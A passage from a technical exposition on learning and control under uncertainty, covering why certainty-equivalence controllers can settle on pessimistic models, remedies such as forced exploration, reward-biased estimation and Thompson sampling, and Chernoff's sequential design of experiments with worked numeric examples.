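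So at some point the candidates still in contention stop moving relative to each other, and with a fixed rule for ties the controller stays with one of them. Every transition it sees afterwards has the same probability under that candidate and under the truth. From any state that keeps recurring, every possible transition eventually occurs, so the two agree in all those states. (The theorem's technical conditions make sure that this covers the whole state space.)

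The result closely resembles the seller's confounding belief, but the controller doesn't need to be uncertain for its mistake to persist, because it never takes the action that would reveal the mistake.

*Adaptive Control of Markov Chains*, an Illinois thesis, treats the points where the controller can settle as equilibria of a game. The players can be pictured as an estimator, who picks the candidate that best fits the data, and a planner, who picks the best policy for that candidate. Once the operator has settled on bad-B and method A, neither player has a reason to change its choice.

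#### The error goes in one direction

Write $J(\nu,\pi)$ for the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and $J^*(\nu)$ for the highest value any policy achieves there. Under its own policy, the limit $\hat\nu$ behaves just like the truth, so

$$J^*(\hat\nu) = J(\hat\nu,\pi_{\hat\nu}) = J(\mu,\pi_{\hat\nu}) \le J^*(\mu).$$

The controller can settle on a candidate that is too pessimistic about the best attainable reward, but never on one that is too optimistic. In the example, the operator can get stuck on bad-B, whose best rate is 75 per cent, when 80 is attainable. If bad-B is true, the operator can't get stuck on good-B, because acting on good-B means using B, which then fails four times in five. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) credit P. R. Kumar and A. Becker with this observation, which led to one of the remedies below, in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation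 for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Mandl's condition

Petr Mandl had proved in 1974 that the most likely candidate converges to the truth if, for any two candidates $\nu \ne \nu'$,

$$\nu(\cdot \mid s,a) \ne \nu'(\cdot \mid s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Under this *identifiability condition*, every step is an informative visit against every rival. By the affinity bound, the rivals' odds then shrink exponentially whatever the controller does, even when it bases its policy on a poor early estimate.

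The repair example violates the condition because the candidates agree about method A. Suppose A succeeded with probability 0.6 under good-B but 0.55 under bad-B. An operator stuck on A would then gain about 0.005 nats per attempt in favour of good-B, and would need about 270 attempts on average to make up for one unlucky failure with B. (Mandl's condition would also require the candidates to differ about breakdowns, but the difference at A is enough for the escape.)

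Mete, Singh and colleagues call the condition restrictive because it rules out any problem where exploring and exploiting really conflict. The condition fails even for a choice between two slot machines if two candidates agree about one of the machines. Karthik and Sundaresan (2021) add in *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* that it is unclear whether the condition is sufficient with infinitely many states.

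Borkar and Varaiya's theorem shows that much less is needed in the finite case. It is enough that no rival candidate matches the true environment under that rival's own policy.

### Ways to keep the controller from settling

#### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to make the controller sometimes ignore its estimate. Karthik and Sundaresan study a decision-maker with a "trembling hand", who takes the intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise picks one uniformly at random. They took the idea from a model of people searching for an odd image among many similar ones.

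If the operator's hand trembles with $\eta = 0.02$, one attempt in a hundred uses the method the operator didn't intend. An operator stuck one failure behind needs 1.67 tests of B on average to draw level, which takes about 167 attempts. But the trembling never stops, so if bad-B is true, the operator keeps using the worse method in one attempt out of a hundred.

So the forced tests should become rarer. Rajeev Agrawal proposed a scheme in 1991 that estimates the environment from the forced observations alone. The probability of a wrong estimate falls exponentially with the number of these observations, which determines how often to force them. For the repair methods, the affinity is $2\sqrt{0.16} = 0.8$, so after $n$ tests of B the wrong candidate is ahead with probability at most $0.8^n$. With about $4.5\ln t$ tests by attempt $t$, this probability is at most $1/t$, so both the tests and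 the attempts that the operator wastes on a wrong estimate grow only logarithmically. The first thousand attempts would include about 31 tests.

#### Random choice among the leaders

Doshi and Shreve (1980), in *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains*, let the controller choose at random among all candidates whose log-likelihood is nearly the highest. They proved that this method identifies the true candidate under a weaker condition than any before, though Karthik and Sundaresan describe it as only slightly weaker than Mandl's condition.

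How much this helps in the repair example depends on what counts as nearly the highest. If good-B stays eligible until failures outnumber successes by four, the operator still gets stuck with probability $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. If the margin slowly widened without limit, good-B would always become eligible again.

#### A bias toward better prospects

The controller only ever settles on candidates that are too pessimistic, so Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, tilted the estimate the other way. In the formulation of Mete, Singh and colleagues, the controller picks the candidate that maximizes

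$$f\big(J^*(\nu)\big)^{\alpha(t)} \prod_{k<t} \nu(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k),$$

where $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha(t)$ grows without limit but more slowly than $t$.

Both requirements on $\alpha$ are needed. Suppose the controller stayed with a rival whose best attainable reward is below that of the truth. The rival's likelihood relative to the truth would converge to a finite limit while the bias in favour of the truth kept growing, so the controller would eventually abandon the rival. A candidate that makes wrong predictions under its own policy loses likelihood in proportion to $t$, and the bias grows too slowly to offset this loss. In the long run, the controller therefore still spends almost all its time on candidates that match the truth under their own policies. Because of the bias, their best attainable reward is at least that of the truth. By the inequality above it is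 also at most that, so the policy is optimal.

With $f(J) = e^J$ and $\alpha(t) = \sqrt t$, good-B has an advantage of $0.05\sqrt t$ nats in the repair example. An operator who is one failure behind, a deficit of $\ln 4$, returns to B after about 770 days. If bad-B is true, the same bias makes the operator try B about 60 times in the first million days.

Kumar and Becker proved that the controller's average performance over infinite time equals that of a controller that knows the true environment from the start. This average doesn't show how much the controller loses while learning. Mete, Singh and colleagues studied a version in which $\alpha$ grows logarithmically and the controller changes its policy only at the start of episodes that double in length. They showed that its total loss over $T$ steps grows like $\log T$. Their result doesn't require a finite list of candidates, but the controller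 must know which transitions are impossible and a lower bound on the probabilities of the others.

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to much larger systems. Agents such as DreamerV3 also separate estimation from planning, since they fit a neural network to past experience and then train a policy on trajectories simulated by that network. Adding a term that biases the simulated transitions toward higher rewards raised DreamerV3's mean score on an Atari benchmark from 97 to 153 per cent of the human level.

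Rodolfo Milito and Jose Cruz also combined estimation and control into a single quantity to minimize. Borkar (1993), in *On the milito-cruz adaptive control scheme for Markov chains*, proved that a similar scheme is optimal even with countably many states and a continuous range of candidates.

#### The least a controller can lose

*Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains* (1989), by Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam, gives a lower bound on the loss for a finite set of candidates and a scheme that attains it for every candidate. The bound applies to *uniformly good* controllers, whose loss grows more slowly than any power of time whichever candidate is true. An operator who always uses A is not uniformly good, because they would lose nothing if bad-B is true but a fixed amount per day if good-B is true.

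The repair example shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose bad-B is true and the operator tests B only $n$ times in $T$ attempts. Each test gives $0.6\ln 4 = 0.83$ nats on average in favour of bad-B. If good-B were the truth, the same discouraging results would therefore occur with probability of about $e^{-0.83n}$, and the operator would then wrongly use A nearly $T$ times. To keep $Te^{-0.83n}$ small, $n$ has to be at least about

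$$\frac{\ln T}{0.83} \approx 1.2\ln T.$$

This is roughly a quarter as many tests as in the fixed schedule above. If good-B is true, the controller incurs no such logarithmic loss, because using B is both optimal and informative.

### Drawing a candidate from the posterior

In *Thompson sampling*, also called posterior sampling, the controller draws a candidate at random from its posterior, follows that candidate's policy for a while, updates the posterior and draws again. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933.

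Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, arrive at the same rule from another direction and call it the Bayesian control rule. They start with one controller tailored to each candidate and look for the single controller that deviates least from the right one, as measured by KL divergence and averaged over the prior. The answer is to take each action with probability

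$$\sum_\nu w_t(\nu)\,\pi_\nu(a \mid h_t),$$

provided that the controller doesn't count its own actions as evidence, which was the mistake in the earlier example of the two boxes.

#### Why the testing continues

Suppose again that good-B is true. However badly B has done so far, good-B still has a positive posterior, so the operator might use B on the next attempt. The posterior of the truth also converges to a positive limit under every policy, so the operator tries B infinitely often with probability one, and the odds of bad-B go to zero. After one failure, an operator who follows the most likely candidate can give up on B, while one who samples would still use it on the next attempt with probability 1/5.

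The same argument works for any rival that differs from the true environment under the true environment's policy. The controller follows that policy in a positive fraction of its draws, so evidence against the rival accumulates at a steady rate and the rival's odds fall exponentially.

Learning is slower if the policy for the true candidate can't distinguish it from the other candidate. Suppose bad-B is true. Method A gives no evidence about which candidate is true, so the operator learns only after drawing good-B and testing method B. Each typical test result makes drawing good-B again less likely. After about $1.2\ln T$ tests, the posterior of good-B is around $1/T$, and another test within $T$ attempts becomes unlikely. The number of tests therefore rises by about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, which matches the lower bound. The posterior of good-B still goes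 to zero, but only at a rate of roughly $1/T$.

A rival survives for good only if none of the policies that the controller keeps drawing separates it from the truth. This does no harm to the average reward. If the rival $\nu$ and the truth $\mu$ agree under both $\pi_\nu$ and $\pi_\mu$, then

$$J(\nu,\pi_\nu) = J(\mu,\pi_\nu) \le J(\mu,\pi_\mu) = J(\nu,\pi_\mu) \le J(\nu,\pi_\nu).$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and both policies are optimal in both environments. The controller may never learn which candidate is true, but not knowing doesn't worsen its long-run performance.

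#### Rare runs can dominate the average

The operator who samples has a less obvious weakness when good-B is true. The average number of wrong draws grows like $1.2\ln T$, just as it does when bad-B is true. With an even prior, the two averages must be equal because, at any posterior $w$, the event that good-B is true and the operator draws bad-B has probability $w(1-w)$, and so does the event that bad-B is true and the operator draws good-B.

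Yet when good-B is true, almost every run contains only finitely many wrong draws. The average number of wrong draws grows because of very unlucky runs. In one run out of 1,024, failures with B get five ahead of successes, and the operator then uses A about 1,000 times on average before trying B again. A lead of six is a quarter as likely and takes four times as long to correct, so each additional failure in the lead adds the same amount to the average. This logarithmic growth is faster than the lower bound requires in this environment.

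#### How long to follow a draw

A controller that draws a new candidate at every step may never follow one policy long enough to learn from it. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) describes two hypotheses that agree in one region and differ in another, which the controller can reach only by following one policy for a sustained period.

The corridor from an earlier section, with 20 rooms and two doors in each, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two candidates differ only in whether there is a reward at the far end. The policy for the candidate with the reward goes through all the rooms, and the policy for the other always takes the door back to the start. If the agent draws a candidate with even odds in every room, it needs about two million steps on average to reach the end. If it draws only at the start, it reaches the end on its second attempt on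 average.

A controller that keeps the same draw for too long doesn't use what it has learned in the meantime. Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2009), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, draw new models only when the agent has tried some state-action pair a set number of times. They also draw several models at once and let the agent plan as though it could choose which of them applies at each step, which biases its plans toward better prospects.

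The test used a chain of five states where the agent must pass up a small reward to reach a large one. When the agent knew the dynamics except for one unknown slip probability per action, the method earned 3,651 in 1,000 steps. An agent that planned with the posterior average earned 3,257, and the best possible policy earns 3,677. With an unrestricted prior over transitions, however, planning with the average earned slightly more than the method, 3,078 against 3,003.

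### What the finite-class theorems assume

Several papers prove that Thompson sampling works for a finite set of candidates. The main ones are the 2010 paper by Ortega and Braun, Gopalan and Mannor's *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014), and Michael Jong Kim's *Thompson sampling for stochastic control* (2017). Gimelfarb and Kim's *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (2023) later relaxed the assumptions of the 2017 paper.

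| Paper | Main assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ortega and Braun | Log odds stay within a constant of their expected path; candidates that look alike under the truth's policy have the same policy | Action probabilities converge to those of the right policy (no rate) |
| Gopalan and Mannor | The start state recurs under every candidate's policy; log-likelihood ratios are bounded; the best policy is unique | With high probability, at most $B + C\log T$ wrong actions in $T$ steps |
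| Kim | Every action in every state separates every pair of candidates | Average posterior of the rivals falls exponentially; total loss stays bounded |
| Gimelfarb and Kim | In one state that keeps recurring, every candidate's policy takes an action that separates all candidates | Same as Kim |

Ortega and Braun's first assumption is much stronger than it looks. Even in independent tests of method B, the log odds deviate from their expected path by about $1.1\sqrt n$ nats after $n$ tests, so no constant can bound the deviation for all $n$. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, also call the assumptions quite strong and do without them in a setting where situations need not repeat. The first assumption isn't needed in finite Markov decision processes either, because Ville's inequality keeps the true environment's posterior probability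 from falling too far, and infinitely many informative visits remove a rival however much its odds fluctuate.

Gopalan and Mannor's controller draws a candidate each time it returns to the start state. They measure how well a policy $c$ separates a rival from the truth by the *marginal KL divergence* $D_c(\mu\|\nu)$, which averages the divergence over states according to how often the policy visits them. If $V_c(t)$ is the number of steps spent following $c$, the posterior of the rival is roughly proportional to

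$$w_0(\nu)\exp\Big(-\sum_c V_c(t)\,D_c(\mu\,\|\,\nu)\Big).$$

Rivals that the optimal policy separates from the truth soon become so improbable that they add only to the constant $B$. The logarithmic term comes from rivals that look just like the truth under the optimal policy but have a different optimal policy. The controller keeps drawing such a rival until the sum in the exponent reaches about $\log T$. The constant $C$ describes the slowest way this can happen for all of them. It is smaller when the candidates are related, because steps taken under one wrong policy can also provide evidence against other rivals. For example, in a queue whose only unknown is the arrival rate, every transition is evidence about that rate.

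Kim assumes Mandl's condition, except that the rewards may also help to separate the candidates. The 2023 version covers many problems where Mandl's condition fails. One of Gimelfarb and Kim's examples is a shop that can't observe demand when it is out of stock. Whatever the demand is, an empty shop should restock, and doing so reveals demand. In another, the operator of a queue sees arrivals only while the queue is open, but under the paper's cost condition, opening an empty queue is always best.

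Following the most likely candidate would also work under either set of assumptions. That candidate's policy would take an informative action each time the special state came up, so no wrong candidate could match the true environment under its own policy. Sampling has an advantage in problems like the repair example, where the best policy for some candidate gives no information. Gopalan and Mannor's theorem covers those problems but allows a logarithmic number of wrong actions.

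There are some informative actions that neither controller will take. Leike and colleagues recount an example by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári in which the most efficient way to learn is to take actions that are certainly not the best. Suppose the operator could shut the machine down for a day to inspect it and learn for certain how well method B works. No candidate's best policy includes an inspection, since an operator who knew the true environment would have nothing to learn from it. An operator who samples will therefore never inspect the machine. If bad-B is true, that operator will keep returning to method B at longer and longer intervals, even though one inspection at the start would have ruled out good-B.

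## An experimenter who chooses which test to run

The operator who samples candidates never inspects the machine, but an experimenter who only wants to identify the true candidate can take any action that gives evidence, regardless of the reward. No agent can learn faster than this experimenter can, and there is a formula for that maximum speed.

The theory began with a 1959 paper by Herman Chernoff, reprinted as *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992). Chernoff starts from the way scientists work. Their first experiments are tentative, and the results give them a more definite idea of the answer. They use that idea to design more informative experiments until the evidence is strong enough to announce a conclusion.

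### Chernoff's procedure

The experimenter has finitely many candidates and finitely many tests, and can repeat any test. Given the candidate and the test, each result is independent of the earlier ones. The KL divergence between the predictions of candidates $\nu$ and $\nu'$ for one run of test $u$ is $D_u(\nu\|\nu')$.

Suppose candidate $\nu$ currently has the highest posterior. To confirm it, the experimenter has to rule out every other candidate, and a test that works well against one may be useless against another. So the experimenter picks tests at random, with probabilities $q(u)$ that make the slowest elimination as fast as possible:

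$$\Gamma(\nu) = \max_q \min_{\nu' \neq \nu} \sum_u q(u)\, D_u(\nu \,\|\, \nu').$$

The procedure repeats three steps.

1. Find the leading candidate.
2. If the odds in its favour exceed a threshold against every other candidate, stop and name it.
3. Otherwise draw a test from the leader's best mix, run it and update the posterior.

For an error probability of $\delta$, a threshold of about $1/\delta$ is enough to leading order. Once the true candidate $\mu$ leads for good, the log odds against its most stubborn rival grow by about $\Gamma(\mu)$ per test. The expected number of tests is therefore

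$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[N] \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Gamma(\mu)},$$

with a relative error that goes to zero as $\delta$ does. If tests differ in cost, the experimenter maximizes information per unit of cost instead.

Chernoff proved this for two hypotheses, and Bessler extended it in 1960 to any finite number. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) recounts this history and also treats tests whose results depend on earlier ones. Albert's *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (1961) removed the restriction to finitely many hypotheses.

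### Two piles of cards

Take two piles of cards again, each of which is either deck 1 or deck 2, but with a different list of candidates:

- both piles are deck 2, which is the truth;
- only the left pile is deck 1;
- only the right pile is deck 1.

A draw from the left pile gives an average of 0.231 nats of evidence against the second candidate and none against the third. A draw from the right pile does the reverse. If a share $q$ of the draws comes from the left pile, the average evidence per draw is $0.231q$ nats against the second candidate and $0.231(1-q)$ nats against the third. The smaller of these is largest at $q = 1/2$, so $\Gamma$ is 0.1155 nats, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes $4.605/0.1155$, or about 40 draws.

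| Share of draws from the left pile | Nats per draw against the slower rival | Draws for an error of 0.01, to leading order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1155 | 40 |
| 75% | 0.058 | 80 |
| 90% | 0.023 | 199 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

In the last row, neglecting one pile leaves two candidates that the draws can't separate, as in the earlier game. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the true candidate converges to 1/2.

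An even split is best only because the two tests are equally good. Suppose instead that, under the third candidate, the right pile is the five-card deck from earlier, which differs from deck 2 by only 0.0095 nats per draw. The best mix then takes 96 per cent of the draws from the right pile, which is now the weaker test, and the total rises to about 506.

The best mix also depends on which candidate leads. If the left pile is deck 1, each draw from it helps distinguish the true candidate from both others, so the experimenter draws only from the left and needs about 20 draws.

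The figure of 40 is close to what a careful experimenter achieves. To reach 99 to 1 against each rival, deck 2 needs a lead of seven in both piles. An experimenter who always draws from the pile with the smaller lead stops drawing from a pile once its lead reaches seven, so the average is $21 + 21 = 42$ draws. Choosing the pile by a coin flip takes longer, because one pile usually reaches seven first and half of the later draws still go to it. Reducing the two rivals' combined odds to 1/99 takes a lead of eight in each pile, or 48 draws on average.

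### Why no procedure can be much faster

The lower bound applies to any procedure that errs with probability at most $\delta$ whichever candidate is true. Let $N_u$ be the number of times the procedure runs test $u$. When it stops, the expected log-likelihood ratio of the true candidate $\mu$ against a rival $\nu$ is $\sum_u \mathbb{E}_\mu[N_u]\,D_u(\mu\|\nu)$.

The procedure names $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\mu$ is true and at most $\delta$ if $\nu$ is true. Whether it names $\mu$ is a yes-or-no fact computed from the data, and such a fact can't have a larger KL divergence than the data themselves. Therefore

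$$\sum_u \mathbb{E}_\mu[N_u]\,D_u(\mu\,\|\,\nu) \;\ge\; (1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

This inequality must hold for every rival. The shares $\mathbb{E}_\mu[N_u]/\mathbb{E}_\mu[N]$ form a mix of tests, so for at least one rival the left side is at most $\mathbb{E}_\mu[N]\,\Gamma(\mu)$. Dividing the right side by $\Gamma(\mu)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the expected number of tests. For the two piles and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $4.50/0.1155$, or about 39. As $\delta$ shrinks, the ratio of the right side to $\ln(1/\delta)$ approaches 1, so the bound matches Chernoff's leading term.

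The bound applies only to procedures that are reliable under every candidate, since an experimenter who always announces "both piles are deck 2" is right without any draws if that is true. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973), a survey of the field, states that a procedure that does better under one candidate must do worse by an order of magnitude under another.

The freedom to stop when the evidence is strong also matters. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) compares stopping this way with fixing the number of tests in advance. If the number is fixed and there are only two candidates, the experimenter can run the test with the largest Chernoff information every time and ignore the results until the end.

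With three candidates, reacting to the results helps. In their example, an event has happened at one of three places, each with its own sensor, and the experimenter can query one sensor at a time. A sensor returns a 1 with probability 0.1 at the place of the event and 0.9 elsewhere. Under the best fixed schedule, the error probability falls at 0.34 nats per query. Always querying the likeliest place raises this to at least 0.445. If the experimenter can also choose when to stop, $\Gamma$ is 1.76 nats. (The paper prints the Chernoff information, 0.51, for this last value, but its own max-min formula gives the KL divergence.)

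### What the formula leaves out

The leading term counts only the tests needed to confirm the true candidate once it is the most probable. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, show how many tests this can leave out. One of several coins lands heads 45 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, and the task is to find the odd one. Chernoff's procedure tosses whichever coin currently looks most likely to be it. Each toss of the odd coin gives an average of 0.0050 nats of evidence however many coins there are, so the leading term predicts 918 tosses to reach odds of 99 to 1.

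| Coins | Formula | Chernoff's procedure, average of 50 runs | No design, average of 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 918 | 1,518 | 2,695 |
| 6 | 918 | 2,713 | 8,896 |
| 12 | 918 | 6,060 | 24,206 |

Choosing the tests still takes far fewer tosses than picking coins at random, but a growing share of those tosses is spent trying each coin until the odd one becomes the leading candidate. Early on, the procedure picks tests that are efficient if the current leading candidate is correct, which it probably isn't. Meeter and colleagues call this waste "initial bungling." By Chernoff's own assessment, the procedure gives an estimate based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many.

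How long can a wrong leader last? The affinity argument for decision processes gives an answer. Suppose a rival $\nu$ leads. If some test separates each pair of candidates, the best mix for $\nu$ separates it from all the others, including the truth. Every test made while $\nu$ leads therefore multiplies the square root of its odds by some $\rho_\nu < 1$ on average. A leader's odds against the truth are at least 1, so the probability that $\nu$ leads at more than $n$ tests is at most $\sqrt{R_0(\nu)}\,\rho_\nu^{\,n}$. The expected number of tests under a wrong leader is then at most

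$$\sum_{\nu \ne \mu} \frac{\sqrt{R_0(\nu)}}{1-\rho_\nu},$$

which doesn't depend on $\delta$. For the two piles, the exact average is six draws. The early stage is negligible in the limit of very small errors, but this constant can be enormous when there are many candidates.

Chernoff's proof needed the stronger condition that every test separates every pair, which the two piles violate. To avoid needing this condition, Chernoff suggested occasionally running a mix of tests that separates all pairs, for example at test numbers that are perfect squares. Nitinawarat and colleagues likewise occasionally run a test chosen uniformly at random. *Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes the initial exploration as lasting a time of order $\log N$ with high probability when there are $N$ tests.

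#### Searching many locations

Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, object that Chernoff's analysis keeps the number of candidates fixed as the error shrinks. They study a search for a target in one of $M$ locations. The searcher can inspect any set of locations at once and gets a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with a fixed probability.

A searcher looks for a target among 1,024 locations, and each inspection gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Inspecting the target's location alone gives an average of 1.76 nats of evidence against every rival, and no other inspection gives more. So Chernoff's procedure always inspects the most likely location, and its formula predicts fewer than three inspections for an error probability of 0.01. But the searcher needs more than 500 inspections on average just to reach the target's location for the first time.

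A limit from information theory explains the gap. The search starts with $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.93$ nats of entropy, and no inspection here can reduce the expected entropy by more than 0.368 nats, so finding the target takes at least about 19 inspections. A noisy version of binary search, which keeps inspecting about half of the remaining probability, finds the target at that speed. But it confirms the target slowly, so it needs about 31 inspections in all.

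Naghshvar and Javidi combine the two methods. Their policy inspects random sets of locations until some candidate's posterior passes a threshold above 1/2. It then inspects the leading location alone, and returns to random sets if the posterior falls back below the threshold. To leading order, the policy takes 21 inspections. They prove that it is asymptotically optimal in both the error and the number of locations, as long as the noise doesn't grow with the size of the set. Their more general policies use other mixes of tests in the two phases but switch phases in the same way.

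They also find that, with enough candidates, the best policy is to guess immediately without testing if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about $\ln M$ divided by the most information one test can give. In the example, that threshold is about 19 inspections.

### Choosing the test with the largest expected gain

An alternative to Chernoff's mix is to run the test with the largest expected *information gain*, which is the fall in the entropy of the posterior. Dennis Lindley proposed measuring experiments this way. George Box and William Hill used an upper bound on the gain that is easier to compute.

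This rule works very well for the two piles. The gain from a draw is largest for the pile whose deck is more uncertain, which is the pile where deck 2 has the smaller lead. The rule therefore needs no coin flips and takes 42 draws on average, the same as the careful experimenter.

It goes wrong when the KL divergence is different in the two directions. Suppose the truth $\mu$ is far ahead and its only rival $\nu$ has a small probability $\varepsilon$. The expected gain from test $u$ is then approximately

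$$\varepsilon\, D_u(\nu \,\|\, \mu).$$

Most of the expected gain comes from the unlikely case in which the leading candidate is wrong, but the rival's log odds fall at the rate $D_u(\mu\|\nu)$. The expected gain and this rate can rank two tests differently.

| Test | Chance of a positive result if $\mu$ is true | If $\nu$ is true | $D(\mu\Vert\nu)$ | $D(\nu\Vert\mu)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
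| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

When $\mu$ is far more probable than the other candidates, the greedy rule runs the second test and Chernoff's procedure runs the first. To leading order, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 12.5 runs of the second test but only 9 of the first. Chernoff also notes that neither Lindley's rule nor the Box-Hill rule is asymptotically optimal except in special symmetric problems, but he gives different reasons. Lindley's rule looks only one step ahead, and the Box-Hill rule only approximates Lindley's.

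At ordinary sample sizes, the Box-Hill rule can need fewer tests than Chernoff's even when it is less efficient in theory. In one problem with three coins, its theoretical efficiency was 80 per cent of Chernoff's, but in simulations stopped at odds of 99 to 1 it needed 140 tosses on average and Chernoff's needed 201. Chernoff's rule in that problem chooses at random, with equal probability, among the coins that don't look odd. When Meeter and colleagues had it toss the coin corresponding to the closest rival hypothesis instead, the average fell to 115. I think this is evidence about the randomization more than about Chernoff's rate, since the modified procedure has the same rate.

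Another greedy rule measures confidence by the log odds of each candidate against all the others together, averaged over the posterior, and picks the test with the largest expected rise in this average. *Extrinsic Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2013) shows that this rise is never smaller than the information gain, and *Policy Design for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Deep Learning* (2018) uses the rule as one of its benchmarks. With one rival left and the truth well ahead, the expected rise is close to $D_u(\mu\|\nu)$, the divergence in the right direction, so the rule picks the first test in the table.

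#### Information gain as a reward

An agent that also seeks reward can add a bonus for information gain, multiplied by a weight, to its ordinary reward, as in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025). The paper proves that such bonuses fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. A bonus for surprising outcomes has no such guarantee and may keep rewarding an agent for watching something random.

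With finitely many candidates, the expected information gains must fade toward zero, because their sum over the whole future can't exceed the entropy of the prior, which is at most $\ln k$ for $k$ candidates.

A large enough bonus for information would make the operator of the machine inspect it. At even odds between good-B and bad-B, an inspection yields 0.69 nats of information and a single trial of method B yields 0.19. But a bonus for only the information gained in the next step would not get an agent through the corridor of 20 rooms, because the first informative observation is at the far end. The agent has to plan for information several steps ahead, and Caron and colleagues build their method around such planning.

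### Knowing enough to act well

Often the agent doesn't need to know which candidate is true. Suppose the card player only has to name the left pile correctly to win. The same answer is then correct under the truth and under the candidate in which only the right pile is deck 1. The player can draw only from the left and finish in about 20 draws instead of 40, with the posterior of the truth still near 1/2. In Chernoff's original problem, the minimum in the formula also ran only over candidates for which a different decision would be right.

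#### Eliminating candidates by their values

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) applies this idea to an agent that has $N$ candidate environments and discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$. The agent keeps a list of plausible candidates rather than a posterior. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted reward, and the goal is a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

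At each decision, the agent finds the best policy for each remaining candidate and compares how much that policy's value differs across the candidates. It follows the policy whose value differs most.

- If the highest and lowest predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, the agent follows that policy for a fixed number of steps, long enough that later rewards hardly matter. It then compares the reward it received with the two predictions.
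- If they differ by less, the agent follows the best policy for any remaining candidate for one step. The candidates nearly agree about the values, so this is close to optimal whichever of them is true.

The true value lies between the two predictions, so at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon/8$. Because a single comparison is noisy, the agent adds up each candidate's errors and drops a candidate when its total is too large to be due to chance. The true candidate's errors average zero, so the agent keeps it with high probability.

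With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best value is at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\ln^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The constants are very large. For three candidates, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible value), the bound on the number of exploration phases alone is in the billions. The result is useful for how it scales, not as a forecast.

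The bound is roughly proportional to $N$, while the number of draws in the duplicate-card game grew only with the logarithm of the number of rivals, because each draw from the deck gives evidence about every candidate. If the prize is instead behind a different door in each candidate, opening an empty door rules out only one, and the agent has to open about half the doors on average. Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $N$ in general.

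The agent may never rule out candidates that agree on the value of every policy in question. In the game where only the left pile matters, it would never find out about the right pile, but it would play just as well without knowing.

#### Identifying the best policy

A 2026 paper returns to the max-min rate. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that explores in episodes of fixed length and then has to name the best policy. The transition probabilities and average rewards can take a continuous range of values, so the list of candidates is infinite, but the formula has the same structure:

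$$\Gamma_\mu = \max_{\pi}\; \inf_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[\text{total KL divergence between } \mu \text{ and } \nu \text{ over one episode}\big].$$

The infimum covers only environments in which no policy that is optimal under $\mu$ remains optimal. An exploration policy $\pi$ takes the place of the mix of tests, because the agent can reach a state only by acting its way there. Any agent that names a wrong policy with probability at most $\delta$ needs at least

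$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_\mu}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

episodes on average. They also prove a limit on concentration itself. Whatever the agent does, the posterior probability that the best policy is not optimal can't shrink faster than $e^{-t\Gamma_\mu}$ over $t$ episodes in the long run.

Their algorithm reaches both limits as $\delta$ goes to zero, assuming that the best policy is unique. In each episode, it finds the best policy under its current estimates. It then draws environments from a widened version of the posterior until it gets one, called the *challenger*, where that policy isn't optimal. An online learning method steers exploration toward evidence that would separate the challenger from the current estimate. This resembles testing against the closest rival, which worked well with the three coins.

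Finding a challenger takes ordinary planning, whereas some earlier methods had to list every deterministic policy. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, there are $2^{100}$ such policies.

Kone and Jamieson report, from 2022 work by Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and others, that an algorithm that keeps its losses low while learning can't also be the fastest at identification in every process. In the repair example, if bad-B is true, an operator who tries method B at every attempt reduces the probability of good-B to about 1 per cent in six attempts. The operator who draws candidates from the posterior soon avoids B, and so needs about a hundred attempts to do the same.

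## An environment in which no situation recurs

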